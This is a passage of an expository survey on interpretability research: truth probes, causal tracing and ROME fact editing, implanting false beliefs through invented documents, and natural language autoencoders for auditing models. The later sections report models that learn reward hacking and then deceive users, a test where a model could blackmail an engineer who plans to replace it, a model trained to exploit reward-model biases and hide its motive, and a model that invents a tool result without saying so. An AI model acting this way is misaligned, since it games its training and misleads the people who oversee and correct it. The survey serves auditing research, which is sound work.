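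With two cities, the model can check each one separately, and the results look like those for simple facts. Performance dropped with three cities, which require the model to count. The last two rows show that the activations contain information about the longer lists that the probe for short lists can't detect. For three-step sums, the models may be unable to work out the answer. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so their results can't show whether the models lack a truth direction or can't do the task.

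The truth direction also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one for bare statements. Different instructions of this kind produced similar directions. They also improved transfer in Llama-3.1-8B. With these instructions, probes trained on two-step sums scored 0.96 on simple facts. Replacing the question with an unrelated sentence shifted the direction less and didn't improve transfer.

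In a control prompt that included the question but not "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. One possible explanation is that after "Answer:", the probe detects the answer the model is about to output. If so, the two prompts yield directions that represent different things, and "truth direction" is a misleading name for at least one of them.

### Statements in context

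Schouten and colleagues (2025), cited by Poulis and colleagues, found that adding a premise before a statement can also shift a truth probe's assessment of it. Some of this sensitivity is desirable. "Greg is a nurse" is neither true nor false of anyone in particular until a text introduces Greg, so a probe that ignored the text couldn't detect what the model believes about his job. But a premise may be false, fictional or merely supposed, and a probe that follows it would then track the text's claims rather than the model's beliefs.

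Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer a reason to expect such sensitivity. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones, so a model that distinguishes the two kinds of text will predict the next words better. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this pattern. It memorized individual facts in a few steps, then, over a much longer period, learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly. They found signs of the same two phases in pretrained language models.

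If truth directions arise this way, they help the model predict text, and they could easily come to track what kind of writer the text seems to have. Role-play can test this. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the eight probes it evaluated failed when models adopted personas with false beliefs. However, a string of wrong answers that misled UnifiedQA hardly affected the probe for that model. The influence of context evidently varies with the model, the probe and the kind of text.

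### A third verdict

All these probes classify statements as either true or false. Without any text about Greg, neither label is right for "Greg is a nurse", but a linear probe still gives the statement a score, and nothing in its training makes that score close to zero. The label-free loss is even less suitable because it penalizes a probability of 0.5.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, drop this assumption with a method called sAwMIL, which allows a third verdict for statements that are neither true nor false. It uses multiple-instance learning, which treats a statement's activations as a bag with a single label, so nobody has to decide in advance which word's activation contains the relevant information. It also uses conformal prediction, which relies on labelled examples to produce a set of verdicts that will include the right one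 at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. If the set contains both "true" and "false", the result is inconclusive.

This distinguishes statements that have no truth value for the model from statements that the probe can't classify, whereas a probability of 0.5 could mean either. But conformal prediction keeps its guaranteed error rate only if new statements resemble the labelled ones. Moving from short lists to longer ones, where Poulis and colleagues found failures, is the kind of change that would break this guarantee.

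### Likely answers instead of truth

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that probes for correctness, safety and social bias detect how strongly the model favours an answer, rather than these concepts. An answer basin is the set of all texts a model could write that lead to the same answer. For "What is 8 + 8?", the basin for 16 includes "16", "sixteen" and every worked solution that ends in 16. The basin's mass is the total probability of those texts. According to the hypothesis, there is a direction in the activations at the end of an answer along which answers from basins with more mass score higher, and the same direction works for different questions.

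Language models usually assign more probability to correct answers, so a probe trained on right and wrong answers could learn to detect either correctness or probability. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues trained pairs of probes to label answers as right or wrong. They trained one probe only on questions where the model assigned more probability to the right answer, and the other only on questions where it assigned more to the wrong one. They tested two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma-3 models on three multiple-choice tests, and compared the probes with a baseline that chose the answer whose wording was most probable under the model. In all twelve combinations of model and test, the first probe did better than the baseline and the second did worse.

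In another experiment, the probes saw no right answers during training. Each pair consisted of two wrong answers, with a label for the one that had more mass. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options each, these probes still picked the right answer most of the time:

| Model | Most probable wording | Probe trained only on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 78.0% |
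| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 83.3% |

Interventions fit the same account. Yu and colleagues added a fixed vector, designed to favour right answers, to Gemma-3-4B on questions about social bias and safety. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong.

The evidence is weaker for answers that models reach by reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, a probe for Qwen2.5-3B trained on questions where the model preferred the right answer chose correctly 78.7% of the time. A probe trained on questions where the model preferred a wrong answer still chose correctly 70.7% of the time, so it had learned more than to pick the answers the model didn't prefer. The experiments also concern answers to questions, and it isn't obvious what the competing answers would be for a bare statement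 such as "Paris is not in France".

Yu and colleagues present their results as evidence against reading these directions as concepts. But a probe that measures how strongly a model favours an answer is close to what someone looking for beliefs would want. When a model is wrong, a probe for its beliefs should track the model's view rather than the facts. The second kind of probe did badly because it was trained on labels that favoured answers the model treated as unlikely. The hypothesis is a bigger problem for detecting when a model gives a wrong answer despite knowing the right one, since a probe that tracks the likely answer would agree with the answer the model gives.

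### What a truth direction measures

Plausible wording cannot explain the best results. Probes trained on suitable data work on negated statements, where a statement's probability is a poor guide to its truth. They also transfer between topics where a classifier given only the words does no better than chance. Many failures do occur because the probe tracks plausibility, especially when it uses early layers or was trained without negated statements.

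Agreement with the text so far can't fully explain the probes' results either. Marks and Tegmark applied their probes to statements with no text before them, so the model could draw only on its stored knowledge. Agreement may still be why models develop truth directions, and it probably explains some of the shifts when researchers add premises, opinions or personas.

That leaves truth and the likely answer, which are difficult to separate because the models get most of the statements right. Where Yu and colleagues did separate them, the probes mostly followed the model's preferences. No probe could be expected to detect truths that the model has no information about, so it also makes more sense to describe the direction in terms of the model's own view. For short factual statements, the best reading is that a truth direction in the middle or later layers measures how strongly the model favours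 a statement in its context. The main exception is the misled UnifiedQA model, whose probe stayed accurate while its answers got worse. For statements that require counting or several steps of arithmetic, the current evidence doesn't support a single direction of any kind.

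## Facts stored in a model's weights, and attempts to change them

Truth probes take a model's activations as input, but any information about Paris that isn't in the model's input must come from its weights. Researchers can't train a probe on the weights directly, because a probe needs many labelled examples and a model has only one set of weights. Instead, they look for the parts of the network that produce an answer, then change the weights and see what else changes along with the answer.

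### Tracing "Paris" through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing. For the text "The Eiffel Tower is in", it works as follows (the probabilities are invented):

1. **Clean run.** The model reads the text normally, and the researchers save every activation. It gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80.
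2. **Corrupted run.** The researchers add random noise to the word vectors for "The Eiffel Tower" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the text is about, and the probability of "Paris" falls to 0.05.
3. **Restored run.** They repeat the corrupted run, but replace one activation, such as the one at "Tower" after layer 15, with its saved copy. If the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.45, that activation has an effect of 0.40.

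Repeating the third step for every layer and position produces a map of the activations that can bring "Paris" back.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. As expected, activations at the end of the text, just before the answer, had strong effects. More surprisingly, so did activations in the middle layers at the last word of the subject, here "Tower". Restoring a single activation there recovered up to 8.7 points. At that position, restoring the MLPs' contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention's contributions only 1.6.

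They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the Eiffel Tower when the model processes "Tower", and that attention later copies the relevant facts to the end of the text. They also conjectured that any of these MLPs could store any fact.

### Replacing Paris with Rome

To test this account, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which changes a fact by altering one table of weights in one MLP. They treat this table, W, as a memory that turns a "key" vector for a subject into a "value" vector containing information about it. (These aren't the keys and values of attention.) An edit has three steps:

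1. Find the key k for "Eiffel Tower" by averaging the MLP's internal activations at "Tower" over about 50 texts that end with the name.
2. Search for a value v that makes the model answer "Rome" when the MLP outputs it, while keeping the model's completions of "Eiffel Tower is a" much as they were.
3. Change W so that it turns k into v.

In its simplest form, the last step is

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

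Here v − Wk is the difference between the value we want and the value W currently gives, and kᵀ is the key written as a row. Multiplying a column by a row gives a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of change to W.

Suppose the key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0) and the key for the Louvre is (0, 1). The value for Paris is (1, 0) and the value for Rome is (0, 1). Before the edit, W = [[1, 1], [0, 0]] gives Paris for both landmarks. The difference v − Wk is (−1, 1), so the formula adds [[−1, 0], [1, 0]] to W. The new table, [[0, 1], [1, 0]], gives Rome for the Eiffel Tower and still gives Paris for the Louvre.

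But suppose Notre-Dame has the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's. Its value changes from (1.4, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), moving partway to Rome. ROME reduces such side effects by replacing kᵀ with a row that gives less weight to directions common among other keys. It estimates these directions from Wikipedia text.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and similar subjects. In GPT-2 XL, the edits made the new answer more probable than the old one for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. Similar subjects should keep their old answer, and it was still the more probable one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. After ordinary training on the new statement, the figures were 87.9% for paraphrases and 40.4% for similar subjects.

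On the project's website, Meng and colleagues describe editing the larger GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When prompted about travelling to the tower from Berlin, the edited model responded as if the tower were in Rome. They take this as evidence that the edit changed what the model knows and not just its wording.

### Whether tracing finds the best place to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used 652 facts that GPT-J knew to test whether edits work best in the layers where tracing indicates a fact is stored. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, where researchers usually edited, but edits within those layers still worked. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained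 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

Edits achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same relationship between tracing and edit success when they scored edits on paraphrases and similar subjects. It also held, with slightly stronger effects, when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it.

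Many layers may be able to store a fact, even though only some of them do. If so, an edit in one layer can override information that the model recalls from another. This fits the conjecture that the middle MLPs are interchangeable, but it also means that a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was originally stored.

Tracing can still be a reasonable guide to which layers to try. Meng and colleagues' edits generalized best, on average over many facts, in the middle layers, where tracing effects were also strong. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used tracing to pick layers 3 to 10 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, but also compared editing results for eight ranges of layers on 1,000 facts.

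### What else should change

An edit can test whether a model holds a belief, because changing a belief should also change what follows from it. Someone who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would expect to travel to Italy to see it and would stop recommending it to visitors in Paris, but wouldn't change their mind about its height. If only the edited sentence changes, the model has just learned a phrase, and if unrelated answers change too, the edit has damaged something else.

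In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) measured both kinds of failure in models with about 100 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Before any edits, the models gave the same answer to two versions of a question only 69.5% of the time on one dataset and 25.8% on another.

The models did better on simple implications. When they correctly judged a statement such as "A viper is a vertebrate", they also correctly judged a consequence such as "A viper has a brain" 85.6% of the time. But a model that had learned the two facts separately would also pass this test. In the reverse test, which is harder to pass by luck, a model that gets the consequence wrong should also reject the original statement. The models did so only 16.5% of the time.

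Hase and colleagues then corrected mistaken answers, using ordinary training and specialized editing methods. After the edits, the models judged 72–76% of the consequences correctly, but they had already judged 58% correctly while they still had the original statement wrong.

Side effects were worse. After an edit to one fact about a person, such as an award they had won, the model's answer to an unrelated question about that person stayed the same less than half the time. After ten edits in a row, it stayed the same at most 7% of the time. Many of these changes replaced one wrong answer with another, since correct answers were more stable.

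To see how a model's beliefs depended on one another, researchers reversed its verdict on each of 8,642 statements in turn and recorded which other verdicts changed. 5% of these reversals each changed at least 3,087 other verdicts. The researchers could not find a reason why particular statements were connected.

ROME avoids much of this collateral damage, but its edits can fail to carry over to related statements and questions. Meng and colleagues point out that GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Similarly, an edit keyed to "Eiffel Tower" that places the tower in Rome may have no effect on a question about Rome's most famous tower, because the question doesn't contain the name that triggers the edit.

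Newer editing methods also have trouble with the consequences of an edited fact. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEdit, which also treats weights as a memory of keys and values, on Llama 3.3 70B. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a false fact, but the model mostly failed to apply the fact in related tasks, and making more edits for each fact didn't consistently help. The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because the facts were detailed stories that had to be cut into single sentences. But real beliefs also come with such detail, and the failure suggests that making many separate edits doesn't produce a belief.

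### Implanting facts with invented documents

Slocum and colleagues had more success with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented texts that treat a false claim as true. They start with a description of a world in which, say, bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Another language model turns this description into 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents of about 500 tokens each. The target model trains on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

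They implanted 24 false facts and measured "belief depth" in three ways.

**Generality.** They gave the model tasks where the fact was relevant but not mentioned. For the cake example, these included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

**Resistance to challenge.** They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

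To test the model's internal representations, they trained ordinary truth probes on general knowledge and checked whether the probes labelled the implanted claim true and the real fact false. In a stricter test, they trained probes on other implanted facts, some true and some false, to look for any direction that still separated implanted falsehoods from truths.

Models trained on the documents did well on the first two tests unless the claim was absurd. Longer reasoning didn't undo the training either. In Qwen3-32B, reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference. The stricter probes showed a clearer division between kinds of fact:

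| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the stricter probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the data ends | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
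| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because the unedited model often already found these false events plausible. Probes may also detect implanted facts for reasons other than disbelief. The invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages, and one of the probes relied partly on features for how normal or hypothetical a text seemed. But independent evidence suggested that the gravity belief was shallow. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, then identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

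When the prompt asserted the false fact, models also applied it in other tasks, and the ordinary truth probes classified it as true. But these models often abandoned the claim when challenged. A high score on an ordinary truth probe can therefore reflect what the model is temporarily treating as true in the current text, as experiments with premises and personas also suggest.

Beliefs usually began to form with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but the documents also had to be varied. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked about the fact directly, but much worse when they tested its consequences. Edits to single sentences probably fall short because a model needs to be trained on a fact in many settings before it will use that fact in new ones.

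Training on the invented documents also had the side effect of making models mention the implanted subject in unrelated conversations. Adding the web pages and marking each invented document with a special prefix greatly reduced this.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* also suggests, with a different test, that training has less effect on less related topics. It trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. Their political shift was weaker on questions further from the training topics, though it still affected their results on a test of gender bias.

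### Beliefs that don't guide later learning

Passing these tests doesn't guarantee that a belief will shape what a model learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied this using reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test to get a high score instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can also start to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by deceiving users. A known remedy is to say in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable, which seems to stop the model from associating it with wider misconduct.

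Jose and Stastny tried to implant the same idea in advance with about 56,000 documents. They succeeded by the usual measures, as Llama 3.3 70B described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debate and approved of its own hacks. They then trained it on 103 coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. Across training runs, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a measure of misconduct, whereas models not trained on the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36 after the same training. The documents seem to have increased misconduct, while the prompt still worked on ordinary models.

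A second experiment used about 19,000 documents to teach a model a new link between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences. After learning to hack, the model judged actions more by their consequences. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, likewise found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on first.

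Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents can add a new association but do not easily override an old one. This may be because their documents came to about 200 million tokens, while a model's original training can run to trillions. They tested only one model and one set of problems, and "reward hacking is acceptable" is a value judgement rather than a fact like the location of the Eiffel Tower. Their result still shows that a model's statements about a subject can change, even under pressure, while older associations continue to influence what it learns.

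### One item or many

ROME is the best evidence that models store facts as separate items, because one small change to the weights can replace an answer without changing the answers about most similar subjects. But edits also work in layers where causal tracing doesn't find the fact, so an edit may not replace a stored item. It may instead add a new response to "Eiffel Tower" that overrides the old one. ROME can separate only an association from a particular name to a particular answer, in one direction.

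A person who believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris also believes that Paris contains the Eiffel Tower, and uses the belief to plan trips and work out what else is nearby. In a language model, these inferences and uses seem to depend on many partly independent associations, which is why a single edit to the weights misses some of them and training on varied documents changes more.

Implanting a belief doesn't require a large change to the weights. Slocum and colleagues could also implant facts with rank-one changes, provided they trained for ten passes through the documents instead of one. However, this kind of training normally alters many of a model's weight tables, so even rank-one changes can be spread across the network. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that a ROME edit, by contrast, leaves a pattern that can reveal which layer it altered.

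The evidence therefore favours a middle position, in which associations are often separable but the facts they make up are spread through the weights. This is awkward for philosophers who require beliefs to be separable, and for developers who want to correct a model one fact at a time, as in a database.

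## Translating activations into sentences

A probe can predict only the kind of label it was trained on. If a model reads that Greg says he is a nurse and concludes that he is lying, a probe for jobs will still output "nurse", and researchers will miss the model's conclusion unless they also have a probe for lying. Even propositional probes can output only combinations of words that researchers chose beforehand. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model needs a method that can reveal something unexpected.

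### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder needs no question. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into an internal code. In the sparse kind, the code lists how active each of many features is in an activation h:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ... + aₙdₙ

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each a is that feature's activity, which is zero for most features. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, often the sum of the a's. Suppose features A, B and C have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). Activities of 1.2 for A and 1.6 for B reproduce it exactly, but so does an activity of 2 for C alone. The penalty is 2.8 for A and B together and 2 for C, so training favours C. There can be more features than numbers in the activation, as in this example.

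Anthropic published its first work with sparse autoencoders in October 2023, on a one-layer transformer. The Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet came from a later, much larger autoencoder.

The features come without names. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe the usual way to name them: a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and labels what they have in common. Researchers then test whether the label predicts when the feature will be active on other text. A label can pass this test by describing something that often appears alongside what the feature responds to, but it may then fail on new kinds of text.

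Even with perfect labels, a list of active features would leave out how the concepts combine. Consider "Greg wants Laura to believe that he is a nurse" and "Laura believes that Greg wants to be a nurse". Both could activate features for Greg, Laura, nursing, wanting and believing. The list doesn't show who wants what, or whether the model believes the sentence, is supposing it for a story or has it as a goal. A feature for fiction would be a clue, but if the text mixed fact and fiction, the list wouldn't show which claims that feature applied to.

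### Asking a model about an activation

Sentences can express these differences, so researchers have tried using language models to describe activations. They can prompt a model with "Describe the meaning of X", for example, and replace the vector for "X" with the activation they want described.

jaisood's blog post *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* describes two methods from 2024. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt designed to elicit an explanation, and LatentQA uses a second model to answer open-ended questions about activations. Activation Oracles, from 2025, extend LatentQA. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) explains that an oracle is a lightly retrained copy of the model under study. It learns from questions with known answers, such as questions about instructions in the model's prompt that the oracle can't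 see.

An oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered scores by about ten points. Some answers were confident but made up. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports a test in which an oracle read a model's activations from just before the model answered "A" or "B". The oracle predicted the answer with an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. Oracles also require someone to think of what to ask, although they can take any question.

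### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

The main subject of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper, which Anthropic published in May 2026, is a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, replaces the autoencoder's internal code with ordinary English. It works in three steps:

1. The model under study reads some text. Researchers copy one activation, h, and scale it to length 1.
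2. The **verbalizer**, a copy of the model, receives h in the gap of a fixed prompt and writes a description z, usually four or five short passages.
3. The **reconstructor**, another copy that keeps only the layers up to the one h came from, reads z and produces a vector R(z).

Both copies then learn to reduce the error ‖h − R(z)‖², the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns through ordinary training, with h as the right answer. The verbalizer outputs discrete words, and gradients of the error can't pass back through them to its weights. It is therefore trained by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward is higher when the error is lower.

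Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8) and the verbalizer produces two descriptions of it. The reconstructor maps "a text about a nurse" to (0.8, 0.6), an error of 0.08, and "a text about a physicist" to (0, 1), an error of 0.40. Training then makes the verbalizer more likely to produce the nurse description for activations like this one.

The score that researchers report is the fraction of variance explained:

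FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation.

This objective doesn't require readable English. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while their FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a "warm start". They ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and describe what a language model must be thinking about at the end of each one, then train the verbalizer and reconstructor on these summaries. After this training, the FVE is 0.3–0.4. During reinforcement learning, they also penalize the verbalizer for moving too far from its initial way of writing.

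They trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, reading a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model. The final FVE was 0.6–0.8. Five tests checked whether the descriptions contained information that the activations should hold. All three NLAs improved on these tests with training, though sometimes only slightly. The NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are more useful for comparing NLAs than for showing that NLAs are needed.

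The researchers also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only a little, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the words.

### What auditors found in Claude

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions kept referring to a Russian speaker long before the model wrote any Russian, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. With a probe or an oracle, the researchers would have had to think of the right question themselves, which would have been hard.

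The descriptions also suggested that Claude sometimes represented that it was being tested without saying so. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail Kyle and gave reasons that never mentioned a test, but one of the NLA's descriptions included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

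To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random positions in each response and counted the response as test-aware if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 16% in a test for destructive actions during coding, where Claude never mentioned being tested, and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

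Nobody can directly check whether Claude believed it was being tested, so the researchers changed things that should affect that belief. They made prompts more realistic, and they pushed activations towards or away from a direction that represents being tested. The measure generally moved as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that this shows only that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use. A representation of artificial-sounding prompts would respond to the same changes. This is hard to rule out, though in the blackmail case even a representation of artificiality would be useful to an auditor. The percentages are also not degrees of belief, since counting 100 positions instead of 50 would raise them.

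A more demanding test used a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training texts included invented research about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit 47 of them, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An automated auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting these biases. Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

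Sparse autoencoders found features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the motive that connected them. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the invented research, which was absent from the NLA's training text. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the dishonest model, so its weights already contained that knowledge. An NLA for a later layer described particular biases but not the idea of exploiting a reward model. Auditors who could search the texts containing the invented research found it without help from an NLA.

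### Why a good score doesn't make a description true

NLAs often invent details. For one line of verse about a man grabbing a carrot, the descriptions quoted earlier text that didn't exist. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or other entity and 24% of claims that gave a specific detail.

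Šekrst and Geld explain why training can leave false claims in these descriptions. Suppose a description links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model has chosen to break some bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the mention of those words to find the right vector. The claim about the model's choice can then be false without lowering the reward. If the claim does affect the reconstruction, the reward depends on whether it moves the vector closer to h, and a false claim can do that as well as a true one.

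Denamganaï proves a more general version. If a verbalizer swapped "believes" and "doubts" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before it started, every reconstruction and score would stay the same, but a human reader would get the model's attitudes backwards. Therefore, no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. The warm start makes such a consistent swap unlikely, but it comes from another model's guesses, so it can introduce other errors.

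*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that tested how much those guesses matter. The researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. One started from ordinary summaries, and the other from summaries that Claude had orders to make false. A judge then checked the descriptions against the text:

| Warm start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
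|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning closed almost the whole gap in reconstruction, but nearly every claim remained false. It also made the ordinary NLA less accurate. The false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly and stayed near the topic, which may be enough for reconstruction. Training did remove material that didn't help reconstruction. When the researchers added a call to destroy Carthage to every summary, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 rounds. These NLAs were much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. But the Opus NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61, which is further evidence that better reconstruction doesn't always mean more accurate descriptions.

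Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a way to tell true claims from false ones. Deleting a true claim from a description worsened reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to judge individual claims. Claims that recurred at several nearby positions were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise reading for repeated themes and confirming them by other methods. However, they could check only claims about the text. Claims about what the model is thinking, which are the ones an auditor cares about, may have a different error rate.

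Researchers can check such claims by editing a description and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. On the carrot verse, the NLA's descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made matching changes to the rest of the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house". In another case, the model learned from its prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made odd answers much more common. These edits evidently affect what the model does, but as Šekrst and Geld point out, the added vector might work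 like a new instruction rather than a change of belief.

### How much a reader can learn

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) audited a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by changing each of 1,517 specific claims to a false alternative and measuring whether reconstruction got worse. It got detectably worse for only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic that the activations were known to encode. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, but hiding their main words ruined reconstruction, so the reconstruction score seems to depend on the gist. Probes could recover little of the specific content from these activations, which suggests that much of it was not there.

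In other cases the activation contains the information, but the description omits it. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt. A linear probe could detect from an activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLAs' descriptions never mentioned it.

Denamganaï also tested whether readers could use descriptions to choose between competing accounts of a conversation. A score of 0% meant guessing without relevant evidence, and 100% meant a perfect ranking. For Qwen2.5-7B, automated readers scored 58–74% at identifying which conversation a description came from. In a harder task, the false accounts differed from the true one in just one or two claims, as when someone needs to establish whether the model thinks Greg is a nurse or only wants to be one. A language model reading the descriptions then scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B,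 compared with 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. Answers from an Activation Oracle scored 19%, little better than the 12% for the NLA's descriptions.

Another objection is that a verbalizer may just guess the original text and comment on it. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports that methods for describing activations can succeed on popular benchmarks without access to the activations. But NLAs must do more than this. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with three versions of the same model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. All three read the same text, and an unchanged NLA gave a different answer for each.

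Descriptions can also reveal information that a model has trouble reporting. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. When a broken tool made a task impossible, the model sometimes invented a result without saying so, and some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records".

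Bazzani and Mossing also improved the method's accuracy substantially by having their NLA read 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of earlier positions, and by adding a final stage of training that rewarded claims a judge could verify. But when they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague. On some tests, such as describing how the model solved a maths problem, longer training made the descriptions less useful even as reconstruction kept improving. The extra reward also covers only claims that can be checked against the text, so it does not directly protect against invented thoughts.

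### Words that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For any activation, it produces a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. The method doesn't use a second language model, so its output can't be a story that such a model made up.

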